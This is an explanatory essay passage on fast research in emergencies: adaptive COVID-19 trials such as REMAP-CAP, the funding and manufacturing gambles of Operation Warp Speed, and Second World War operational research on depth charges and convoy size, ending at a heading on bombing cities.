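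*The Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for Community-acquired Pneumonia (REMAP-CAP) study* (Angus, Berry and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial groups treatments into "domains", such as antibiotics, steroids and influenza drugs. A computer assigns each patient one option in each domain they are eligible for. One patient might get a particular antibiotic with a week of hydrocortisone, and another might get the same antibiotic without hydrocortisone. The first four domains allowed 240 combinations. Each domain has its own appendix to the protocol, so investigators can add a treatment without rewriting the rest.

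The trial has no fixed size. At regular intervals, statisticians use all the results so far to calculate the probability that each treatment is better than its alternatives. They report a treatment as superior when that probability passes 99%. The larger a treatment's effect, the fewer patients the trial needs to reach that threshold.

The investigators registered the trial in 2016 and had money for 4,000 patients, but it had enrolled only 340 by the end of 2019, according to Science in Public's *Which treatments will save lives in ICU?* A funder who judged it on results that December might well have closed it. However, by January 2020 it had approval and was enrolling patients in 52 intensive care units in 13 countries.

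REMAP-CAP's core protocol already contained a dormant category for patients with a pandemic infection, and it provided for a working group to manage its activation. The details came in the *Pandemic Appendix to the Core Protocol* (2020), dated 31 January 2020, when the virus was already spreading. The appendix lists planning, approval and practice beforehand as the three requirements for research in an epidemic.

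*Witness Statement of Professor Anthony Gordon* (2024), written for Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, describes the trial's switch to COVID-19, which Gordon led in the UK. The investigators redefined who could join, added COVID-19 drugs and replaced the main outcome, death within 90 days, with a score for each patient. Patients who died in hospital scored −1. Survivors scored the number of days, out of 21, on which they needed no machine or drug to support their lungs or heart, so a survivor who spent two weeks on a ventilator scored 7. The score gave answers sooner and showed how long patients would occupy scarce beds. It is harder to interpret than a death rate, though, because a drug can raise the average score by shortening illness without preventing any deaths.

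REMAP-CAP enrolled its first COVID-19 patient on 9 March 2020, the day the RECOVERY team started drafting its protocol. Years of preparation had put REMAP-CAP ten days ahead of RECOVERY, but RECOVERY was first to show that steroids save lives. When RECOVERY announced its dexamethasone result in June, REMAP-CAP's investigators analysed their own data on hydrocortisone and found a 93% probability that it helped. To reach 99% with the same measured benefit, they would have needed about two and a half times as many patients.

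RECOVERY had far more patients to draw on because it took anyone in hospital with COVID-19, whereas REMAP-CAP took only intensive care patients until 18 May. REMAP-CAP had just 12 British hospitals before the pandemic and did not get the government's priority status until 31 March. It later expanded to 143 hospital organisations, but over the whole pandemic it enrolled 5,580 people in Britain, about half as many as RECOVERY had enrolled by 8 June 2020.

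REMAP-CAP did better on questions about the sickest patients, who are fewer but die more often. Gordon reports that it was the first trial to show that the arthritis drug tocilizumab saves lives among these patients. Of those on usual care, 35.8% died, compared with 27.3% of those given tocilizumab or a similar drug, sarilumab, which is about one life saved for every 12 people treated. Gordon notes that more than a million COVID-19 patients had received tocilizumab by the end of 2022, and suggests that this could mean close to 100,000 lives saved. The trial's death rates imply about 85,000 lives saved per million patients, and only if those patients were as ill as the people in the trial.

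By Gordon's count, the trial reported on 14 treatments, of which five probably helped, three did not work and six may have done harm. Full doses of the blood thinner heparin improved survival in patients who were not critically ill, but did not help those in intensive care and may have harmed them. A doctor who assumed the first result also applied to the sickest patients could have made them worse.

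### Protocols in a drawer

REMAP-CAP kept a trial running between pandemics. A cheaper option is to write a protocol, get it approved and leave it unused until an outbreak. ISARIC, an international network of clinical researchers, and the World Health Organization had produced one for recording how patients with a new infection fall ill and recover, and British hospitals used it in 2020. Such a study describes a disease quickly but assigns no treatments, so it can't show whether a drug works. PREPARE's *Final Report Summary*, from the European Union programme that helped to fund REMAP-CAP, also credits pre-arranged protocols and data forms with letting its studies enrol COVID-19 patients from the start, though this is the programme's assessment of its own work.

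Gordon is sceptical about dormant protocols. He argues that writing a protocol and getting it approved are only small parts of a trial, and that British regulators reviewed urgent studies rapidly anyway. Hospitals still have to train staff, obtain drugs and collect data, and he thinks an active trial is the best way to do this. He runs a trial that needs permanent funding, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the history of earlier epidemics partly supports him.

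### Trials that missed their epidemic

In the influenza pandemic of 2009, doctors gave antiviral drugs to tens of thousands of hospital patients and learned little from it. Rojek, Martin and Horby (2020), in *Compassionate drug (mis)use during pandemics*, found published reports of 33,869 courses of treatment. Registered trials with public results covered 592 patients, and none of those results appeared before the emergency ended in August 2010. The two trials they found in published papers began enrolling 244 and 275 days after scientists identified the virus. By then, cases were falling and half of the observational studies that followed patients forward had stopped enrolling.

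Starting a trial before the pandemic was not enough either. Two influenza trials open since 2007 together enrolled 109 patients with the new strain, and their investigators did not publish until 2013.

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa ended before a trial much like REMAP-CAP could enroll patients. The review *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* describes a platform trial of Ebola treatments whose design Scott Berry led before he worked on REMAP-CAP. Ethics committees in the United States and Sierra Leone approved the trial. It is apparently the one that Glasziou and Tikkinen mention, which investigators could not launch before the outbreak that began in 2014 had subsided.

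*Approval delays in multi-country COVID-19 trials* cites at least 14 studies or committees from 2009 to 2017 that called for faster ethics review in emergencies. COPCOV, the trial the paper examines, tested hydroxychloroquine for preventing COVID-19 and still missed the peak of cases.

European countries with plenty of patients had the same trouble. In *Hurdles for the Delivery of Multinational Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Hout, Mouncey and colleagues (2025) measured how long REMAP-CAP took to start in each of 19 countries. The trial used the same documents everywhere, so differences in the protocol can't explain why some countries took longer than others.

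| Step (median days) | UK before the pandemic | UK during it | Other countries before | Other countries during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a contract with a hospital | 196 | 5 | 224 | 183 |
| Getting a protocol approved | 19 | 8 | 109 | 115 |
| From approval to the first patient | – | 26 | – | 116 |

Adding the last two rows gives a rough estimate that a new treatment submitted on 11 March 2020 would have reached its first British patient in mid-April and its first patient in a typical other country in late October. French regulators approved the trial's steroid protocol in six days. In Italy, one of the first European countries the virus overwhelmed, approval took 642 days, including a rejection and the resubmission of an unchanged document.

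Van Hout and colleagues argue that quick review did not lower standards, because protocols changed little even where reviewers took longer. This is only weak evidence, because the trial was well designed and a fast review might still miss the faults of a poorly designed one.

Some of the delay came from treatment guidelines rather than regulators. Glasziou and Tikkinen write that many countries' local guidelines included unproven drugs, which obstructed random assignment. Gordon explains that a doctor who reads such a guideline may think the best treatment is already known and be less willing to let a computer choose. Blood plasma from recovered patients illustrates the problem. Gavi's article says that hundreds of thousands of Americans received it. Ten small randomised trials, with about 1,600 patients in total, could not distinguish a 40% reduction in deaths from no effect. The RECOVERY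 trial randomly assigned 11,000 patients and by January 2021 had found no material benefit.

### What could be improvised

The protocol was the easiest part to produce quickly. RECOVERY's investigators submitted theirs four days after they started, although they were adapting a proven design. A single team can also quickly choose an outcome to measure, as REMAP-CAP's investigators did when they replaced theirs. Getting hundreds of separate teams to choose the same outcome after they have begun is much harder, which is why the results of so many early trials could not be combined.

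Countries could speed up approvals and contracts only where somebody had the power to do it. The British government gave a few trials priority and stopped hospitals from negotiating over their contracts, and France passed a law for fast-track approval. Many other countries set up expedited procedures, but their median approval time did not fall. Gordon's doubts about pre-approved protocols therefore fit Britain better than most of Europe, where months of waiting were the main obstacle. Even in those countries, advance approval could cover only the general design. Nobody could have approved a test of tocilizumab for COVID-19 before the disease existed, and REMAP-CAP's rules require a separate ethics application for each change to its treatments.

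Nobody could have trained a national network of research nurses in March 2020. But a simple trial needs less expertise, and Glasziou and Tikkinen report that many hospitals with little research experience were among RECOVERY's best recruiters. Linked records also take years to build, but they were probably less essential than the nurses, because RECOVERY's staff also recorded deaths on a one-page form, and Solidarity got its results from more than 30 countries that shared no record system. Records are most valuable when they replace forms entirely. In the TASTE trial, Swedish doctors tested a device for removing clots during heart attacks by adding random assignment to a national register of heart patients. They assigned 7,244 people in under three years and collected no extra data, according to Buccheri and colleagues.

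At first, Britain had no independent panel to decide which drugs deserved testing, and doctors, companies and the public inundated REMAP-CAP with proposals. A national panel began sending it recommendations in September 2020, after the first wave. Gordon thinks the panel should have started earlier and also decided which trial would test which drug.

### What remains in 2026

Some of the emergency rules have become permanent. Investigators in Britain can now add a hospital to a trial without applying for a major amendment. Since 2022 the European Union has had a single application system with fixed deadlines, but adding a hospital there still counts as a substantial change. British regulators' 48-hour reviews were only for the emergency, and Gordon doesn't think that pace could continue or needs to.

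The trials have lasted longer than the emergency. RECOVERY was still testing COVID-19 treatments in December 2024. REMAP-CAP now covers influenza and bacterial pneumonia as well as COVID-19, and includes children and patients outside intensive care. It has enrolled more than 13,000 people since 2016, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*. REMAP-CAP's *Current Protocol Documents* still lists the pandemic appendix. PREPARE has ended, but it led to a permanent research foundation called Ecraid.

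Funding is the main uncertainty for REMAP-CAP. Gordon wrote in 2024 that the trial would continue for as long as it could find funding. Its entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *An international platform trial for severely ill patients with community-acquired pneumonia or COVID-19*, gives December 2026 as the planned end, although investigators often extend such dates.

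## How did Operation Warp Speed shorten vaccine development?

RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP tested drugs that companies already made, but nobody had a COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020. Developing a new vaccine usually takes ten years or more. In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments that aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Americans began getting vaccinated outside trials on 14 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome.

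### The usual order and the overlapping one

Vaccine developers normally finish one step before they pay for the next. They try the vaccine on cells and animals, then on fewer than 100 healthy people (phase 1), then on up to several hundred (phase 2), and finally on thousands, to see whether it prevents illness (phase 3). They expand their factories after regulators approve the vaccine. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that developers follow this order partly to save money. Each phase is expensive, especially the later ones, and its results show whether the next is likely to succeed.

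| Step | Usual practice | Under Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before the first human trial | Partly during human trials |
| Review before phase 3 | Up to six months | About three weeks |
| Start of phase 3 | After the earlier phases | While phase 1 was still running |
| Full-scale manufacturing | After approval | During the trials |
| Government orders | After approval | Before phase 3 results |
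| Size of phase 3 | Usually hundreds to thousands of people | About 30,000 (Moderna) and 44,000 (Pfizer) |
| Safety follow-up | At least six months, for a full licence | Median of two months for emergency use, then continued |

Some companies also skipped work. One had already run more than ten toxicology studies of vaccines built the same way, so it did not repeat them for COVID-19. Another chose a dose that was very likely to work instead of looking for the lowest effective one. It accepted that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary, which would leave fewer doses for others when vaccine was scarce.

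Operation Warp Speed saved time mostly by reducing how long developers had to wait. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, said his team had worked out which parts of the process it could accelerate and which it shouldn't (Simunaci, *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*).

### What stayed at full size

All six companies in the programme collected safety and antibody data from small groups before starting phase 3. In phase 3, some volunteers received the vaccine and others a placebo, and the researchers waited for people to fall ill. If 100 of 15,000 people fall ill on the placebo and five of 15,000 on the vaccine, the efficacy is 1 − 5/100, or 95%. *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022) describes how data monitoring committees compared case counts in the two groups at points fixed in advance, and notes that the FDA wanted an efficacy of at least 50%. Pfizer's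 and Moderna's vaccines both reached about 95%.

A much smaller trial would have taken longer to accumulate enough cases. If 1% of unvaccinated people catch the disease in three months, a placebo group of 15,000 produces 150 cases and a group of 500 produces five. A large trial also reveals more about side effects, but it can miss rare ones. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as one in 5,000. Severe allergic reactions occurred about 11 times per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 times per million doses of Moderna's, too rarely for a trial of this size to measure. Regulators detected them, and the rare blood clots linked to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, by monitoring the public.

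The shorter follow-up was a compromise. The FDA reasoned that most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination, but two months of data could not show how long protection would last. The first trials also excluded children and pregnant women.

The FDA authorised these vaccines for emergency use, as it had hydroxychloroquine, but it demanded much stronger evidence for the vaccines. It required at least one well-designed phase 3 trial that showed safety and efficacy in a "clear and compelling manner". *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* adds that the agency reviewed the planned outcomes and statistical power of government-backed trials under its standard procedures.

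Some researchers wanted to go faster by replacing phase 3 with trials in which they would deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* describes this proposal from March 2020, which might have saved months. A small trial of this kind can measure protection quickly, but researchers would still need a large safety study to find uncommon side effects.

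The programme also set up its vaccine trials so that researchers could compare the results, which they could not do with many early drug trials. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes the shared network of trial sites and laboratories, which used harmonised protocols for this purpose.

### Six candidates on three technologies

*Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, reports that fewer than 7% of vaccine candidates sponsored outside industry ever get a licence. The programme therefore backed six candidates at once, two on each of three technologies. Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the virus's spike protein. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca put instructions for the same protein inside a harmless virus. Novavax,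 and Sanofi in partnership with GSK, made the protein itself and added an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. GAO reports that no licensed vaccine had used mRNA or a carrier virus.

If each of six candidates has a 30% chance of success and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

But two vaccines built the same way can fail for the same reason. Suppose each technology has a 50% chance of working against the virus at all, and a candidate has a 60% chance of success if its technology works. Each candidate still has a 30% chance of success. The chance that both candidates using the same technology fail is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.58, and the chance that all three pairs fail is 0.58³, or about 20%.

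| Portfolio | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Six candidates, unrelated failures | 88% |
| Two candidates on each of three technologies | 80% |
| Six candidates on one technology | 50% |

D'Souza and colleagues cite other economists' estimates for 20 COVID-19 vaccine candidates. The four strongest each had a 28.8% chance of success, so if their failures were unrelated, there would be a 74.3% chance that at least one would work. But three of the four used inactivated virus, which made them more likely to fail together, and accounting for this lowered the figure to 63.1%. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 65.8%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6% chance of success. With all 20 candidates, the chance of at least one success was still only 87%, because the model allowed for the possibility that no vaccine would work.

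The twentieth candidate added just 0.2 percentage points to the chance of getting a vaccine. If a vaccine is worth $1 trillion to the country, those 0.2 points are worth $2 billion, so some economists urged the government to back 15 to 20 candidates. Outside an emergency, it would make more sense to try the candidates one at a time and stop at the first success. But if each takes a year, the fourth would not be ready until the end of the fourth year.

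### Building the factory early

At-risk investment means paying for a later step, such as manufacturing, before knowing whether the earlier step will succeed. If the vaccine works, the company needs the factory anyway, so building it early costs little extra. If the vaccine fails, the factory is wasted. With p as the chance of success, V as the value of the time saved and F as the cost of the factory, building early pays when

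p × V > (1 − p) × F.

If a $1 billion factory is built early for a vaccine with a 30% chance of success, the expected waste is $0.7 billion. Building early is therefore worthwhile only if the time saved when the vaccine succeeds is worth more than $2.3 billion. One estimate put the cost of the pandemic to the United States at $26 billion a day. Even if an earlier vaccine prevented only 1% of that cost, saving nine days would justify the factory.

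V is much smaller for a company than for the country. A company gets roughly the same price for a dose whether it sells it this year or next, and receives nothing for reopened schools or infections prevented among strangers. It therefore waits for approval unless somebody else covers the risk.

The formula leaves out the scarce staff and materials that factories needed. For all six vaccines, the government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it move its suppliers' orders to the front of the queue. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), this began to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine.

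### Contracts and leadership

The government funded companies' work in advance and also promised to buy doses. D'Souza and colleagues use an example to explain why it needed both. Suppose developing a vaccine costs $1 billion, and one company has a 50% chance of success and another has 10%. The second company will take part only if success pays at least $10 billion. If the government offers both companies that reward, it should expect to pay $5 billion to the first and $1 billion to the second, or $6 billion in total. Covering both companies' costs in advance takes only $2 billion. But a company funded in advance has less reason to hurry or to drop a hopeless project, whereas a price per dose rewards deliveries.

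Much of the money went through flexible agreements that let officials negotiate different terms with each company. Pfizer was to receive $19.50 a dose, but only after its vaccine was authorised and delivered. Moderna was paid as it reached milestones. Its price was $12.25 a dose for the first 100 million doses, with a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021. The government could cancel the contract if the vaccine failed. Five of the companies let federal officials into their factories to watch for problems, but Pfizer did not.

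Slaoui led the science, and General Gustave Perna, an army logistics specialist, ran operations. Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) reports that the programme's board could make decisions without White House clearance. Each vaccine had one team, and every federal agency except the FDA had to inform the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer. *Maintaining Warp Speed* found that vaccine developers preferred this to the government's earlier, fragmented system.

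Concentrating power in a few people also made their interests matter more. *Operation Warp Speed and the COVID-19 Vaccine* (Thiagaraj and Schulman, 2021) reports that Slaoui had been on Moderna's board and owned shares in several companies that stood to benefit. It also criticises the programme for not publishing its criteria for choosing companies, which it says fed conspiracy theories and vaccine hesitancy.

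### What the money bought

Most accounts put the programme's cost at $18 billion, but some officials say it was as high as $30 billion. The table combines Thiagaraj and Schulman's figures for spring 2021 with each vaccine's later history in the United States.

| Developer | Orders | Separate development money | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $6 billion, 300 million doses | None | Authorisation on 11 December 2020 |
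| Moderna | $5 billion, 300 million doses | $954 million | Authorisation on 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1 billion, 100 million doses | $456 million | Authorisation on 27 February 2021, later restrictions because of rare blood clots |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion, 100 million doses | Not listed separately | Authorisation in July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, 300 million doses | Not listed separately | No authorisation |
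| Sanofi and GSK | $2 billion, 100 million doses | $31 million | No authorisation, after disappointing early trial results |

Four of the six vaccine candidates succeeded, far more than anyone could reasonably have expected. But by the end of January 2021 the companies had released only 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the goal. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Too few plants could fill vials, and one manufacturer waited up to 12 weeks for supplies that had once been ready to ship within a week. Weekly releases rose from about 8 million doses in the winter to 24 million by March.

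The worst manufacturing failure was at a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions. The government had paid since 2012 to keep the plant ready for a pandemic, and required Emergent to prove it was ready by making 50 million doses of flu vaccine by June 2020. Emergent failed, but that same month the government gave the company a $628 million contract and later assigned it two vaccines. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson announced that workers had contaminated 15 million doses of its vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's. Outside auditors had been reporting poor quality control since 2020, and FDA inspectors then found peeling paint, dirty equipment and badly trained staff.

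Paying for a factory before a vaccine has passed its trials is a reasonable gamble, since nobody can know the result sooner. Paying for the Baltimore plant was a much worse gamble than necessary, because the plant had already failed a test of the ability the government was paying for. The pressure to find capacity probably explains the decision.

### How much did the programme add?

Some of the fastest work came before the programme existed. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that scientists at Moderna and the NIH finalised their vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, two days after receiving the virus's genome. The first volunteer was dosed 63 days later, in March, two months before the government announced Operation Warp Speed.

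Vaccine developers could work quickly because of earlier research. The coronavirus's spike protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and government scientists had learned from the SARS virus how to hold such a protein in its original shape, which is a better target for antibodies. Researchers had been developing mRNA medicines since the late 1980s. The US military's research agency gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million in 2013, and by the end of 2019 the company had five mRNA vaccines in human trials, though none on the market.

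D'Souza and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the Second World War. A wartime commission built on research from the 1930s to produce the first licensed American flu vaccine in under two years, while crash programmes to develop vaccines for anthrax and other less well understood diseases failed. They argue that a crash programme suits a problem with a precise goal and mostly settled science, a condition that also applies to proposals to copy the approach for AI.

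Pfizer's success raises further doubts about what the programme contributed. Pfizer took no American development money, paid for its own factories and still got the first authorisation, a week before Moderna. But it did have a guaranteed buyer, priority for supplies and a regulator that gave companies quick answers, and its partner BioNTech received $445 million from the German government.

Moderna had never sold a product and could not have taken the same risks. In the four weeks to 27 March 2021, the government distributed an average of 21.1 million doses a week: 11 million from Pfizer, 8.9 million from Moderna and 1.2 million from Johnson & Johnson. Without the programme, Americans would probably still have had a vaccine that winter, but perhaps only half as many doses.

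One study estimates that the vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths in the United States in their first ten months. That number includes deaths prevented by Pfizer's vaccine, so it overstates the programme's own effect. A better test of the spending is how much time it had to save to pay for itself. Economists estimated that having the programme's manufacturing capacity three months sooner was worth $390 billion, or about $4.3 billion a day. At that rate, the programme repaid $18 billion if it saved four days, and $30 billion if it saved a week. The estimate depends on a model of the pandemic's costs, but if the programme saved even two months, the estimate would have to be too high by roughly a factor of ten for the spending not to have paid for itself.

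### Prices and public return

Critics asked what taxpayers got in return for funding much of the research and carrying much of the risk. The United States paid $19.50 for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine, while the European Union paid $14.70. For Moderna's, the United States paid about $15 and the European Union about $18. Each paid less for the vaccine whose development it had supported. Moderna told Congress that it would not sell at cost, while Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca said they would not make a profit during the pandemic.

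Defenders of the prices can point to an estimate that early capacity was worth $5,800 to the world for each person's course of vaccine. The United States paid at most about $40 per course, so the purchase was a bargain, but that doesn't settle how the companies and the public should have divided the gains.

The government also had little control over the technology. Officials told GAO that the companies already owned most of the patents and know-how. Five of the six contracts let the government have another manufacturer make the vaccine if the company decided to stop producing it, but not if the company had quality problems or sharply raised its price. Officials expected competition between several vaccines to keep prices down.

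The programme also had less lasting benefit than it might have. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises it for being temporary, reactive and limited to COVID-19, and says that it moved from research to buying and distributing doses once the first vaccines existed. D'Souza and colleagues write that the government then struggled to coordinate work on vaccines against new variants.

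## How did wartime scientists advise commanders with little data?

D'Souza and colleagues compare Operation Warp Speed with a wartime predecessor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised much of America's military science in the Second World War. OSRD followed its projects from the laboratory to the factory, paid for rival approaches at the same time and took on some of the risk of manufacturing. Its results included radar-controlled bombs and the malaria drug quinacrine. The Manhattan Project, which developed the atomic bomb, also pursued rival approaches at the same time. It built three large plants to enrich uranium by three untried methods, and used some uranium from each. OSRD also supported statisticians at Columbia University, among them Abraham Wald, who studied damaged aircraft and quicker ways to test munitions.

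New weapons took years to arrive, so commanders had to make better use of the ships, aircraft and bombs they had. Operational research, the scientific study of operations in progress, was meant to help them. The Naval Submarine League traces it to A. P. Rowe, a British scientist who helped the air force put its new early-warning radar to use before the war. The physicist Patrick Blackett first advised on air defence. He then worked for Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted German submarines (U-boats), and moved to the Admiralty in December 1941. The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* laments that naval operational research began only in the war's third year. The US Navy formed its own group in May 1942 under the MIT physicist Philip Morse.

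### How the groups worked

*Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) describes how wartime scientists advised commanders. A small group of scientists reported directly to the officer who made the decisions. Some of them went to forward air bases, where they questioned crews who had just landed and improved the reports crews already had to file. A central group compared the reports, chose a measure of success and worked out a rough theory of what affected it. The scientists then predicted what a change would do, the commander decided whether to try it, and the next operations showed whether the prediction was right.

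Wartime scientists could sometimes advise commanders within a day. An analyst who had just arrived at an army camp noticed soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits at two washing tubs and two rinsing tubs. Washing took three times as long as rinsing. If rinsing took one minute, two washing tubs could serve 40 soldiers an hour, while three washing tubs and one rinsing tub could serve 60. The camp turned one rinsing tub into a washing tub, and on most days the queue disappeared.

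Morse and Kimball distrusted the opinions of experienced fighters, because people remember exciting events and forget the others. They preferred to track measurements over time. In the Bay of Biscay, analysts calculated the area that aircraft effectively searched per hour of flying. By the autumn of 1942 this area had dropped to about a fifth of its earlier level, because the Germans had fitted U-boats with receivers that picked up the aircraft's radar. New radar on a shorter wavelength restored it in 1943, until the Germans built receivers for that wavelength too.

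### Depth charges set too deep

Coastal Command's aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, bombs that explode at a preset depth. At the start of the war, crews set them to 100 or 150 feet. According to Lancaster University, planners chose these depths by estimating how deep a U-boat could dive between spotting the aircraft and the explosion.

The independent scholar Timothy Walton describes how Coastal Command's analysts found the flaw in setting depth charges to explode at 100 feet. A 250-pound charge could destroy a U-boat only within 15 to 20 feet. In about 40% of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds, so it was too near the surface for a charge exploding at 100 feet to hurt it. The setting was right for U-boats that had dived deep, but by then the aircrew no longer knew where to aim, because a submerged U-boat moving at six knots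 travels about 600 feet in a minute.

The analysts recommended a setting of 25 feet, giving up on the deep U-boats to concentrate on the ones that crews could see. Walton writes that convincing the Air Staff took a long process of gathering evidence, and that the Air Staff changed the settings gradually.

About 40% of attacks on visible U-boats sank them in 1944, up from 2% or 3% in 1941, a 13-fold to 20-fold increase. The depth setting can explain only part of this. Morse and Kimball, who drew mostly on American examples, credit a change of setting with doubling the results. If it did the same for Coastal Command, other improvements must account for a further factor of seven to ten. The historian Colin Baxter emphasises a depth charge filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive. The analysts had also recommended better fillings, so they may deserve some credit for that too. Their 1941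 figure is uncertain, since Baxter counts only one U-boat sunk by Coastal Command before 1942, but an error in it could hardly explain the whole increase.

### Larger convoys

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys protected by warships. Many people thought large convoys were dangerous because a U-boat that found one would have more targets. Naval Gazing's blog post *OR in the Atlantic* adds that large convoys were slower and crowded the ports. According to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League, Blackett's conclusion contradicted Royal Navy doctrine, and before recommending larger convoys he asked himself which size he would choose if his own children had to sail to America.

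*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter by US Navy analysts, gives figures for the North Atlantic convoys that groups of U-boats attacked in 1941 and 1942. The last column can be calculated from the others and the average convoy size.

| Ships in convoy | Attacks | Average number of escorts | Ships sunk per attack | Share of convoy sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 64% |
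| 15–24 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 25–34 | 11 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 19% |
| 35–44 | 13 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 45–54 | 7 | 6.5 | 4.9 | about 10% |
| 55 and over | 2 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 14% |

Morse and Kimball point out that the right measure of how convoy size affected safety is the share of ships lost. A U-boat that got among the ships sank about as many in a large convoy as in a small one, so each ship in the large one was safer. An officer who looked only at ships sunk per attack would conclude that convoy size made little difference.

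A large convoy was also easier to guard. A convoy with four times as many ships covers four times the area, but its perimeter is only twice as long, so four times as many escorts can sail half as far apart.

The table leaves out convoys that escaped attack, so it can't show whether U-boats found large ones more often. The navy analysts checked this with 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. They lost about one ship each on average, whether they had 20 ships or 60, so a ship in the largest convoys faced about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest. The analysts admitted that the losses were too few to put the statistics beyond question. But if losses had grown in proportion to size, the largest convoys would have lost nearly three ships each.

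Larger convoys slowed deliveries by keeping ships in port longer. If a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port, and larger convoys lengthen the port stay to 20 days, each round trip takes 30 days instead of 25, and the fleet carries a sixth less cargo over the same period.

The same analysts asked whether ships should sail in convoy at all. American coastal ships carried only 69% as much cargo in convoy as they could have carried alone, because they waited for convoys to form and then sailed slowly. The analysts assumed that 4% of convoyed ships and 20% of independent ships would be lost per month at sea. Independent ships would carry more cargo in each of the first three months. After that, so many would have sunk that convoys would carry more each month, but the convoys' total would catch up only after six or seven months. The best choice depended on how long the war would last. The analysts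 leaned towards convoys because sailing alone in a long war seemed a somewhat worse mistake than using convoys in a short one.

Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, argue that the case for large convoys depended on how the Germans fought. U-boat captains slipped through the escorts and attacked individual ships. If they had instead fired salvos from a distance at the convoy as a whole, a large, dense convoy would have been easier to hit. By this argument, a convoy four times as large would present twice as many ships per mile of horizon, doubling the chance of a hit. British naval analysts had seen this danger and written about it in secret.

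Lloyd and colleagues simulated a salvo attack on SC107, a convoy of 42 ships that lost 15 to 14 U-boats in 1942. In the simulation, 16 U-boats sank 29 ships, about 70% more per U-boat than in the real battle. The figure is rough because the team set up its model with data from only two convoy battles and assumed that the escorts would not react in time. Still, the wartime scientists' advice was good only as long as the enemy did not adapt to it.

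### Looking for a factor of three

In a passage quoted in Liberty Corner's *hemibel thinking* (2004), Morse and Kimball write that successful operational research usually improves results by "factors of 3 or 10 or more". Their rule for hurried work was that a first study should look for gains of that size, which requires data accurate to only one significant figure. They measured in hemibels. A bel is a factor of ten, so a hemibel, or half a bel, is √10, or about three.

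Large effects can be detected with much less data than small ones. Suppose that an old patrol route produces about eight U-boat sightings a month. If a new route triples that number, one month on each route gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the new route adds only 20%, an equal chance of detecting the difference requires about 430 sightings on the old route and 520 on the new one, which would take more than four years to collect.

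Early COVID-19 trials were looking for much smaller effects than wartime analysts were. A trial of 120 patients would have had a 70% chance of detecting a drug that cut deaths by a factor of three, from 25% to about 8%, but even dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated patients by only about a third. Rough studies worked better in the war partly because analysts were studying new operations that nobody had yet had time to improve.

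In one example, Morse and Kimball applied the rule to aircraft searching for U-boats. A patrol plane that flies at 150 knots and can see 10 miles to each side should search 3,000 square miles an hour. In two regions, aircraft achieved about 300, mainly because U-boats spent much of their time submerged and lookouts got tired. In a third region, they achieved only about 100. The analysts broke down the flying there by distance from the coast. Three quarters of the hours were flown close to shore and under 1% far out, though an hour close to shore was only a tenth as productive. Commanders had not noticed, because most sightings came from near the shore, where most of the planes were. The commanders then moved some of the flying outwards. U-boats there soon became more cautious, but the outer patrols still made about three times as many sightings per hour as the inner ones.

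Large differences can mislead too. Sightings per hour once jumped in another region because U-boats had come closer to shore and stayed on the surface longer. They returned to their earlier pattern a month later. A lookout routine introduced just before the jump could have wrongly appeared to be the cause.

Smaller gains are even harder to attribute to the scientists' advice. Coastal Command's analysts found that U-boats spotted the aircraft first in about 60% of encounters, so they recommended painting the aircraft white instead of black. According to Walton, aircraft then caught U-boats on the surface about 20% more often, but U-boat crews may also have been getting worse training.

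### The dispute over bombing cities

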